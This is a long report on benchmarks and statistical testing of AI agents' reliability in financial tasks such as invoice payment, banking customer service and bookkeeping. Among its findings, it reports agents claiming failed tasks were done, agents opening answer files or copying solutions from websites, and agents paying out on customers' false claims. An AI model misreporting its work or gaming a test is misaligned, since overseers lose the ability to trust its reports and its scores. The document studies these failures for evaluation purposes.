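METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how success rates fall as tasks get longer. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it, and its tasks are mostly in software. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, these were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of about 11. For earlier models the ratio was often closer to five.

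Newer models can do much longer tasks, but the gap between the tasks they complete half the time and those they complete 80% of the time is a warning to anyone who needs higher reliability. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time and 12-minute tasks 80% of the time. If the type of curve METR uses held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 17 seconds. That figure is not a reliable estimate, because it extends the curve far beyond the data and a few faulty test tasks would be enough to distort it. It also may not apply to paying an invoice, which is more routine than most software work.

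### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures that accuracy scores hadn't predicted, including a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the user's confirmation. The Princeton researchers borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics for them.

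| Dimension | Metrics | A failure at the furniture maker |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same | The agent pays an invoice in one run and rejects it in the next |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | "Settle INV-20871" works and "pay the Musterholz bill" doesn't |
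| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | The agent is 95% sure of a wrong account number |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | The agent pays an invoice twice |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model did the 26 cleaned-up airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a general assistance test that involves browsing the web and working with files. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats.

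Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the Princeton group's website, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

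The tracker doesn't yet cover the models that followed, so it can't show whether the trend has continued. The size of the gap also depends a good deal on how the researchers calculate reliability. The two models below are from opposite ends of the airline ranking, with figures from their entries in Princeton's tracker, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
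| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Safety (not part of the overall score) | 0.55 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.70 seems generous for an agent that fails four tasks out of five. The robustness metrics compare an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions with its own normal accuracy, so the accuracy of an agent that is nearly always wrong can't fall much further. The formula for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent gets 1 if it succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 1 if it fails in all five. The group chose this deliberately to measure reliability separately from ability, but a weak model can therefore start with a high score and have little room to improve.

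The overall score also leaves out safety, which improved a great deal between these two models. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in about 64% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in about 6%. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. But a company that mainly cares about wrong refunds would see far more progress in these figures than in the overall score.

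The researchers have disclosed other weaknesses. Four outside readers found a mistake in the first version of the consistency formula, which gave a task zero unless all its runs had the same outcome. The final paper corrects it. The researchers switched off the setting that adds randomness to a model's output where they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the ones tested. They used only one program to run the agent loop on each benchmark, and another program might produce different results.

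A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate measure, since a model that is always right is also consistent and safe. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy, and that current models are well short of that on realistic tasks. They are clearly right about the airline tasks, but the objection is much stronger for the telecom tasks.

### Wrong charges and refunds

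For the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check each conversation for four kinds of violation: changing a booking without authority, charging or refunding the wrong amount, failing to verify the customer's identity, and letting the customer talk the agent out of following the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common across the models. Newer models broke far fewer rules overall, and severe violations were rare.

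It makes sense that amounts would cause the most trouble. An agent may have to combine a fare with several of the airline's rules to calculate a refund. Copying a total from an invoice is easier for the furniture maker's agent, but the job gets harder when it has to subtract a credit note and an early-payment discount.

The result is less certain than the accuracy scores, because a language model made the judgements and could have made mistakes. It also comes from 26 airline tasks, far too few to estimate how often an agent would get a refund wrong in another business.

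### What the single score leaves out

τ-bench gives every failed task zero, so a refund that is $1 too high counts the same as one that is $1,000 too high. The earlier comparison of Agents A and B showed how badly an error rate can mislead when amounts vary. Nothing prevents the makers of a benchmark from recording the sum at stake in each task, but a single success rate discards it.

Failed attempts also do different amounts of harm. An agent in τ-bench can transfer the customer to a human, but if the correct solution was a refund, it scores zero, just like an agent that refunds the wrong order. In a real shop, the transfer takes a few minutes of an employee's time, while the wrong refund costs money and may also drive the customer away. A developer who tunes an agent to raise its score has little reason to teach it caution, because on such a task guessing sometimes earns a point and asking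 for help never does.

An agent also has to know when to ask. Rabanser and colleagues measured this by comparing an agent's confidence in tasks it got right with its confidence in tasks it got wrong. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was more confident about a randomly chosen right task than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could help somewhat in choosing which payments a clerk should check, but many errors would still get through. The researchers also asked for the agent's confidence only after it had finished, when an instant transfer would already have gone out.

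This matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably could be a useful assistant yet unacceptable if it works alone. The furniture maker could have such an agent draft payments for review long before the agent is reliable enough to send them itself.

Benchmarks also contain few unusual cases. Yao and colleagues deliberately gave their shop and airline simpler databases and rules than a real company has. A furniture maker deals with part-deliveries, invoices in the wrong currency, and suppliers that have merged and changed their names. If one invoice in 500 has such a problem, a test with 115 tasks will probably contain none, even though these invoices may cause most of the agent's errors.

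Scores also depend on the test conditions. When Sierra tested the same kind of customer service over simulated phone calls, agents solved 31–51% of tasks with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. The best text agents solved about 85%. Many calls failed because the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't identify the customer.

Finally, the test itself may be wrong. The Princeton group left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. *Benchmark*, the group's description of the remaining set, lists problems that include wrong passenger details in the answer key, flights dated in the past, and answers that required the agent to cancel flights against the policy. An agent that followed the policy would have failed that last kind of task. The models' accuracy rose when the researchers removed the faulty tasks. Faults can also raise a score, and Cao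 and colleagues found cases where the simulated customer's odd behaviour let an agent succeed by accident.

Agents may also have seen the answers. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* reports that the group withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. While checking GAIA, the group found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the solutions. It has blocked access to both.

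Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. When the best agent solved 35% of the airline tasks, a few wrong answer keys hardly affected the comparison between models. But the furniture maker wants to know whether its agent makes one mistake in 100 payments or one in 1,000. If 1% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong answer keys, a perfect agent would score 99%, and an agent that made one mistake per 1,000 tasks would score almost the same.

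## How well do agents perform on financial tasks?

None of the shop, airline or telecom tasks involves a bank account or a set of books. Several newer benchmarks do, and agents score lower on most of them. Some of these benchmarks compare the records an agent leaves behind with the correct ones, so a wrong transfer counts as a failure. Others grade only the agent's written answer, so they are tests of analysis even if the agent has tools that can change the books.

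### Customer service at a simulated bank

In March 2026 Sierra added a banking test, τ-Banking, to its family of benchmarks. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 97 tasks, in which the agent works in customer service at a fictional bank, Rho-Bank. Customers want to open accounts, replace lost cards or dispute transactions. The bank's rules and products are described across 698 documents. An average task needs information from about 19 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the longest takes 33.

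The agent also has to discover most of its tools. It starts with 14, and another 51 appear only in the documents. To use one of those, it must read the right document, unlock the tool by name and then call it.

In one task, a customer called Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's procedure, slightly shortened, goes like this:

1. Check for pending disputes, replacement cards on order and an unpaid balance. The agent should find that Nakamura owes $75, and pay it from the customer's checking account once the customer agrees.
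2. Check whether the bank has already tried to keep this customer within the past year.
3. Ask why the customer wants to leave, and record the reason.
4. Offer a remedy. A customer who objects to the fee and has been with the bank for at least two years can have it waived for a year.

The simulated customer accepts the waiver if the agent offers it, but has instructions not to ask for it. As in τ-bench, the final database has to be correct, so τ-Banking tests actions that change the database, including a few that move money.

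The best agent solved about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well when they searched the documents with ordinary command-line tools.

| Model and access to the documents | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, command-line search | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.2, search engine that matches by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, command-line search | 24.7% | 9.3% |
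| GPT-5.2, given the right documents | 32.7% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% |

The best pass^4 without help, 13.4%, amounts to 13 of the 97 tasks. For the last two rows, Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task required, so they had nothing left to search for, and the better of the two still failed 60% of the time. Finding the rules was therefore only part of the difficulty, and applying them correctly was harder. When given all 698 documents at once, the models scored 12% or less.

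The researchers checked the test for faults. Two people who hadn't written the tasks reviewed each one, and annotators found serious mistakes by the simulated customer in only 4 of 194 conversations.

### Why the banking agents failed

Shi and colleagues had language models write an explanation for each failed conversation and then grouped the explanations. They describe four patterns.

| Pattern | Share of failures | Example |
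|---|---|---|
| Poor searches and unjustified assumptions | about 23% | A customer asks which account has the best referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Complicated links between products | about 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a bonus rate when another account pays more without one |
| Doing things in the wrong order | about 5% | The dispute and credit-limit task below |
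| Believing the customer | about 4% | The agent pays out credits for disputes the bank hasn't decided |

These examples cover less than half of the failures, and the harm they would do varies a lot. A customer with a slightly worse savings account loses a little interest, while an agent that credits undecided disputes gives away the bank's money.

In the **dispute and credit-limit task**, the customer asks the agent to dispute a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit. Many agents dealt with the requests in the order they heard them:

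1. The agent files the dispute, which is now pending.
2. The agent requests the higher limit.
3. The bank automatically rejects the request, because its policy rules out an increase while a dispute is pending.

Shi and colleagues say the dispute must be resolved before the agent submits the credit request. Under the rule as they state it, requesting the increase before filing the dispute would also avoid the rejection. Either way, the agent needs to know the rule on credit limits before it files the dispute. An agent that looks up each procedure only when it reaches the relevant request will read that rule after it has already filed the dispute.

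Another task has two such traps. Jordan Chen asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. A new savings account also requires an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the checking account would leave Chen with only a 12-day-old one. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts first, then move the money and close the old ones. Chen objects that it's more logical to close the old accounts first, and the agent has to explain why that won't work.

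The accounts department has rules like these too. If the furniture maker's agent pays an invoice in full and then processes the credit note for damaged timber, each action is correct on its own, but doing them in that order means the company has paid too much.

In the task about undecided disputes, the agent files disputes and the bank's system replies that they are under review. The customer then says all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking whether this was true. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in their test, where agents became more cautious after somebody assured them that a missing record was fine. The two tests used different models and wording, but a company would be unwise to assume its agent will be sceptical at the right moment.

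### Banking scores in late 2026

Agents have roughly doubled their scores since March. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a best score of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max in its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* (the test's current name), with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 within a point. But the company has since replaced the benchmark in its main index with one that covers more kinds of office work, so it may not have run the newest models on τ³-Banking.

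Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, lists scores on its *APEX Benchmarks* of 59.8% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 58.1% for Gemini 4 Argon and 55.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out the same month but aren't in the top five, either because they scored lower or because Mercor hasn't tested them. The benchmark has only 97 tasks, which gives the scores a margin of error of eight or nine points in each direction, so the order of the top five means little.

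The test has also changed. τ³-Bench includes more than 75 corrections, some of them to banking tasks, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench*. In August Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a later version that corrected the grading of some conversations in which the agent had recovered from a problem. Errors in the benchmark may therefore have caused some of the failures in March. But Artificial Analysis reported that the August change had little effect on its overall scores. Corrections alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 25.5% to nearly 60%.

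The best agent on Mercor's list fails about two in five banking tasks. That would be a poor result for a human employee with the same documents, although neither company reports a human score.

### Bookkeeping

The furniture maker's invoices are more like the tasks in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026), a benchmark that Mercor built with Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set at the end of a month at ten invented companies. The agent might have to reconcile two accounts, post suppliers' bills or explain why costs exceeded the budget. It gets a short request and no list of files, and has to find about seven relevant files itself.

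Experts broke each correct answer down into about 14 facts or judgements, and a language model checked whether the agent's answer contained them. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of these criteria. No model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), or more than 2.6% in all eight attempts (pass^8). On 93 of the tasks, no model ever gave a complete answer.

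One of the public sample tasks concerns a law firm that pays some costs for its clients and later recovers them. The agent had to compare the firm's ledger of these advances with the account for them in its books. Muse Spark 1.1 found that both showed $0.00 and reported that they matched. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense when they belonged in that account. The agent had seen the bills but hadn't opened the document showing that the firm could recover the fees, and it took the zero balance as a sign that nothing was wrong. It met 11 of the 24 criteria.

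A clerk who only compared the two totals would have missed the error too.

In 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, Benchek and colleagues attributed most failures to faulty reasoning about documents the agent had already found, and none to tool use. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a report from a charity's programme director as written permission from the donor and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular purpose. The tool call would have looked normal to anyone who hadn't read the donor's conditions.

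There are good reasons to treat the low scores with caution. Benchek and colleagues chose 160 tasks on which three leading models had done badly, so the tasks are harder than a typical month's work. Mercor, which sells training data, also has an interest in showing that models need more of it, though nothing suggests that it distorted the results.

The grading also makes pass^8 too low. The model that graded the answers recognised 97.4% of the criteria that human experts considered met. If its mistakes were independent, it would give full marks to a perfect answer with 14 criteria about 69% of the time, and to eight such answers in a row about 5% of the time. The effect is probably smaller, because the mistakes probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria. Still, a pass^8 of 2.6% partly reflects the grader's inconsistency.

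The test is also too lenient because the grader checked only the agent's final message. The agents had tools for changing the accounting records, and 26 of the tasks were about entering data, but an agent that described the right entry and posted a different one could get full marks. APEX-Accounting is therefore a better test of whether an agent understands the books than of whether it can be trusted to change them.

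Scores have risen here too. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now reports that the best model meets 71.5% of the criteria, although the test has shrunk to 100 tasks, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Even the best models complete only a small share of the tasks in full on the first try.

Each of these companies is shown at a single month-end, so the agent never has to work from books that contain its own earlier mistakes. It did have to in an older test, AccountingBench (2025), in which the firm Penrose had agents close the books of a real software company and compared the results with a human accountant's. Errors built up over the months, because each month's books start from the previous month's balances. The models of 2025 are long out of date, but better models don't remove this problem. If the furniture maker's agent records a EUR 600 bill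 twice in January and nobody notices, the February books will start by showing that the company owes EUR 600 too much, and the agent may well pay it.

### Office work across several programs

In *AutomationBench*, from the automation company Zapier, each task creates a small simulated company with its own email, spreadsheets, customer records and other software. The agent gets a request and can't ask questions. Afterwards a program grades the agent by checking the data in every application, and ignores whatever the agent says about its work. It checks for actions that shouldn't have happened as well as those that should, so an agent can't pass by emailing everybody.

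In a sample task from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent has to mark a EUR 120,000 deal with Meridian Corp as won and report its value in dollars to the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name. The exchange-rate spreadsheet lists a rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so an agent that reads the wrong row will report $132,000 instead of $156,000. The rules about whom to notify are in an old email. Zapier classes this as a sales task, but accounts departments face the same problems when they pay suppliers.

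When *AutomationBench* appeared in 2026, the best models scored below 10%. The finance tasks seemed especially hard. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that the models it tested completed about a third of the objectives in finance, roughly half the rate in customer support. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Neon completed 65% of Zapier's finance tasks without any mistakes. Finance was no longer the hardest area, as the best scores were 46% in support and 43% in human resources.

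After a jump this large within a year, older scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Scores also depend heavily on how a benchmark counts partial success. Artificial Analysis runs the same tasks in *AutomationBench-AA* but gives credit for each completed objective, unless the agent breaks one of the company's rules and scores zero for the task. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure but completed only 41.6% of tasks in full without breaking a rule. Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 79.3%, and it completes about 94% of all objectives if rule violations don't count.

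A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but the most relevant one for an agent that changes financial records is the share of tasks completed in full, because failing one objective can do harm even when the agent meets the others. For example, it might pay the right supplier and update the ledger but email the bank details to the wrong company.

In one analysis, Zapier also found that agents usually reported failed tasks as done. A Claude Opus model did this in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. These are older models, but Li found a similar pattern with duplicate payments.

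### Tests of analysis and tool use

Most other financial benchmarks provide less evidence about write actions. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 long tasks collected from investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The best agent completed 24.0% of them in January 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 84.2% on Mercor's current list. Part of that increase may come from a change in scoring, because Mercor ranks its accounting test by criteria met, not by tasks completed. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), most of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest involve creating or editing documents. A mistake in a company valuation can be very expensive, but a banker can read the valuation before anyone acts on it.

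Some benchmarks test how models call financial tools. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) connects models to these tools through the Model Context Protocol and separates tasks that need a single tool from those that need several tools or a longer conversation. *FinTrace* (2026) evaluates the whole sequence of calls in long financial tasks, which could help catch an agent that reaches the right answer without making the necessary checks. *Herculean* (2026) goes beyond looking up information and covers trading, hedging, market analysis and auditing. It criticises earlier financial benchmarks for giving models a fixed set of information, when real work requires them to take several steps and react to the results.

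General workplace tests include few finance tasks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3% on Mercor's run of it. Only five of GDPval's 220 public tasks come from accountants and auditors, as Benchek and colleagues point out, so a model could fail all five and still score almost 98%.

### Are these tests too hard or too easy?

An agent that fails 40% of τ-Banking's tasks has a failure rate more than 300 times the furniture maker's limit of one wrong payment in 800, but this overstates the gap because the limit applies after every check and most of the failures aren't wrong payments. A company with a narrow, well-built agent could argue that the benchmarks are a poor guide to that agent's performance.

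The argument has considerable merit. The furniture maker wouldn't hide the payment tool in one of 698 documents. It could restrict the agent to invoices from forty known suppliers and pass everything unusual to a clerk. AutomationBench forbids the agent to ask questions, and Benchek and colleagues left out tasks that needed a person's help. As a result, neither test gives an agent credit for stopping when it is unsure, and nor does the earlier τ-bench.

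But the benchmarks also suggest that better engineering has limits. When Claude Opus 4.5 received exactly the right documents in τ-Banking, about four fifths of its failures remained. Benchek and colleagues also tried a second program for running the agent loop, modelled on the one Ramp uses for its own agents. It checked each tool call before running it, blocked repeated calls and carried out write actions one at a time. Scores rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and most of that came from a single model. This suggests that a well-designed program can't make up for an agent that misunderstands what a document permits, though the test didn't use Ramp's actual product and left out the specialised instructions that a real deployment would have.

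The benchmarks may also be too easy in some respects. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers write more clearly than real people do and vary less in what they know about banking. AutomationBench keeps all its data on one machine so that every run starts from the same state, which presumably rules out the delayed orders and outdated lists that led to so many duplicates in Li's experiment. τ-Banking's tasks are public, so developers can study them, and a model trained on similar ones will do better on the test than at a bank with different rules. Zapier and Mercor keep their main tasks private for this reason.

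Which of these matters more depends on the job. Paying a regular supplier's invoice is much simpler than anything in τ-Banking or APEX-Accounting, so the furniture maker's agent will probably do far better than these scores on ordinary invoices. A bank that offers an agent to the public has less control over who uses it and what they ask. Its agent would face tasks much like τ-Banking's, from people who are harder to understand, and could easily do worse than 60%.

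## How much testing would show that an agent is reliable enough?

No benchmark contains the furniture maker's own invoices, so the company has to test its agent on them itself. Suppose it runs the agent on 59 old invoices in a simulation, and the agent gets all 59 payments right. This is encouraging, but an agent that gets one payment in fifty wrong on average would also get all 59 right about 30% of the time.

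### Error-free trials

If an agent gets a share p of its payments wrong and its errors are independent, its chance of getting n payments right in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 59 payments, p comes to 5%. For longer tests, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. This approximation is less accurate for short tests. By the exact formula, a robot that succeeds in 20 trials out of 20 could still fail 13.9% of the time, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world.

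| Upper limit on the error rate | Error-free payments needed | Wrong payments a day at that rate, out of 5,000 | Time the furniture maker needs, at 400 payments a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 250 | Under a week |
| 1% | 299 | 50 | About three weeks |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 5 | Seven and a half months |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | One every two days | More than six years |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a company that makes 5,000 payments a day would have five wrong ones to find and correct every day, but it could collect 3,000 test cases in an afternoon. To test its own limit of one wrong payment in 800, the furniture maker would need about 2,400 error-free payments, or six months of work. Because that limit applies after all the checks, the test has to include them as well as the agent.

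Benchmarks have far too few tasks to show that an agent is reliable enough. The best agents still fail about two in five of τ-Banking's 97 tasks, but even a perfect score would leave an upper limit of 3% on an agent's failure rate, 24 times what the furniture maker can accept.

An agent that gets 299 payments right may well have an error rate far below 1%, which is an upper limit and not an estimate. It probably needs a rate that low to pass, because the test allows no errors. An agent that gets 0.5% of payments wrong is comfortably within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 payments without an error. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

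### Audit samples and the first mistake

Auditors have used samples of about this size for decades. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is unlikely to exceed a tolerable rate of 5%. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at the US agency that supervises national banks, includes a table with the same sample sizes of 59 and 299. For a 5% limit, examiners need 90 items for 99% confidence and 45 for 90% confidence. The total number of payments doesn't affect these figures unless it is small, so a bank with a million payments a month doesn't need a larger sample than the furniture maker.

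If a company tested its payment agent on 59 payments and found no errors, it would have shown only that the agent probably gets fewer than one payment in twenty wrong.

A single mistake makes the test a good deal longer.

| Upper limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 | About 6,290 |

If the agent gets one of the 59 invoices wrong, the upper limit on its estimated error rate rises from 5% to 7.8%. In the PCAOB's example, two mistakes in 60 give an observed rate of 3.3%, but this is still too risky for a 5% limit because the true rate could be about 10%.

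These figures hold only if the company decides on the size of the test beforehand. A development team will want to correct the agent's instructions after each mistake and start again. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 5%, on 59 fresh invoices each. There is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect result by luck. The OCC forbids its examiners to change the tolerance or the confidence level once they have selected their items. Stopping a test early because the agent is failing does not make a false pass more likely. *CORE-RL* (2026), on the certification of automatic control systems, recommends adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, which saves effort on agents that have already failed too often.

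### Why the true limit is higher

All of this assumes independent trials that resemble the agent's future work. Neither assumption is likely to hold for an agent that pays invoices.

A company short of test cases might run 100 invoices 30 times each and report 3,000 error-free payments. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why this is much weaker evidence than 3,000 different invoices. With M invoices and N runs of each, the variance of the measured success rate is:

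(τ² + w/N) / M

Here τ² is how much the agent's chance of success varies from one invoice to another, and w is how much its results vary between runs of the same invoice. Extra runs reduce only w/N. Suppose an agent always gets 98% of invoices right and always gets the other 2% wrong. Its w is zero, so the standard error is 1.4 percentage points whether each of the 100 invoices is run once or 30 times, compared with about 0.26 points for 3,000 different invoices. If such an agent makes no mistakes on the 100 invoices, the upper limit on its error rate is 3%, rather than the 0.1% it would be after 3,000 different invoices with no mistakes.

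Different invoices can also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. If the 3,000 come from 40 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either always correctly or always wrongly, the company has run only 40 independent tests. This matters little while the company keeps the same 40 suppliers, because it has tested all their layouts, but it has learned much less about how the agent would read a new supplier's invoices.

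Test cases also tend to be easier than live ones. The easiest invoices to collect for a test are those a clerk filed neatly, while the awkward ones may exist only as a chain of emails and a phone call. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. The OCC also tells its examiners that a sample supports conclusions only about the period it came from. A test on spring invoices therefore doesn't cover the December rush, when suppliers send year-end corrections.

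The past payment records used to grade the agent may also be wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the general point that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it. If clerks made errors in 1.4% of past payments, as the earlier data-entry estimate suggested, about 42 of 3,000 would be wrong before any check. Even if reconciliation later caught most of these errors, the company would have to investigate every disagreement between the agent and the records, because the agent would be right in some of them.

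Finally, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a survey of how established engineering methods apply to AI, argues that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use. A new model, prompt, tool or workflow may make the old results invalid.

### Sampling by value

A random sample is as likely to include a EUR 40 courier bill as a EUR 250,000 machine purchase. Suppose a company makes 9,980 payments of EUR 1,000 in a month and 20 of EUR 250,000. A random sample of 299 payments has about a 55% chance of including none of the large ones, although they make up a third of the money.

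Auditors can give each euro, rather than each payment, the same chance of selection. The company lists its payments, which total EUR 14.98 million, and divides that total by 299 to get an interval of about EUR 50,100. It picks a random euro within the first interval and every 50,100th euro after that, then checks the payments that contain those euros. Any payment larger than the interval is certain to be selected, so the sample includes all 20 large payments and about 199 of the small ones. If all of these are correct, the company can say with 95% confidence that no more than about EUR 150,000, or 1% of the money, was paid incorrectly.

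This method is good at finding overpayments. At this interval, a payment of EUR 12,480 has about a 25% chance of entering the sample, but if the agent sends EUR 1,248,000, the payment is certain to enter it. For the same reason, the method is bad at finding underpayments, and it can't find an invoice that the agent never paid. The PCAOB warns that an auditor who samples only recorded items won't find the omitted ones. The furniture maker can avoid this problem by sampling from the invoices it received instead of the payments it made.

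Auditors may also divide payments into groups and sample each one, a method called stratification, which IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022) covers. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners check 31 loans from three sales channels and find two exceptions, both among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to estimate that channel's error rate, but the examiners know where to draw the next sample. The furniture maker might group its invoices by currency or by whether they have credit notes.

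### Replaying past cases

The cheapest test is to run the agent on past invoices in a copy of the company's systems, with a payment tool that sends no money. The copy has to show the records as they stood before each invoice was paid. If the list of recent payments already includes the payment to Musterholz, the agent should refuse to pay again, and a careless tester would count the refusal as an error.

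The company should also set aside some invoices for a final test. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose using one set of cases to choose the rules for human review of a given agent's work, freezing those rules, and then testing the agent and the rules together on different cases. They tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. On their own, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a human to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. A 76% target would be useless for payments, but the same procedure works with a higher one.

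A replay also shows whether the agent does the same thing twice. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined 2,957 runs on two invented financial tasks with 50 cases each. In the first task, the agent looked into a suspicious transaction and chose whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. In the second, it repaired, escalated or quarantined financial records with faulty data, such as a negative price. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every run reached the same decision, and the percentage in which every run called the same tools in the same order.

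| Model | Runs per case | Transactions: same decision | Transactions: same tools | Data: same decision | Data: same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68 | 41 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

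The smallest model was the most consistent, even though it had eight runs in which to differ and the larger commercial models had three. More runs make unanimity less likely. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of cases over three runs but only 43% over eight. However, the settings favoured the small models, which ran with randomness switched off, while the Claude models used their default settings. The program also filled in a standard decision whenever it couldn't read the model's answer, so some of the agreement may be artificial. Claude Opus 4 did only half of the data cases.

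The individual cases are more informative than the averages. Claude Sonnet 4 quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs, but called the tool that escalates the problem to a human only in the first. An agent that behaved this way for the furniture maker would make the right payment every time but tell the manager about the suspicious invoice only one time in three.

A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times on each of 100 cases of the same two kinds. On average, 94–95% of the runs of a case ended in its most common decision, but only 45–52% followed its most common path, meaning the same tools with the same arguments and results. The lowest possible score with three runs is 33%, when all three differ. Many of the differences were probably harmless, such as a reworded explanation, but others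 changed the information the agent received. In one case, Sonnet 5 worded its search for earlier repairs slightly differently between runs, so one run found nothing and the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

A consistent agent can still be wrong. Khatchadourian also tested two automatic checkers that decide whether a banking agent may take a proposed action, running each of 108 invented situations three times. The first checker was 98.7% consistent, but only 54.5% of its answers matched the bank's rules. The second was 93.1% consistent, and 82.6% of its answers matched. A company with a limited testing budget should therefore spend most of it on new invoices, and repeat just enough of them to see whether the agent's failures are intermittent.

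### Working beside the staff

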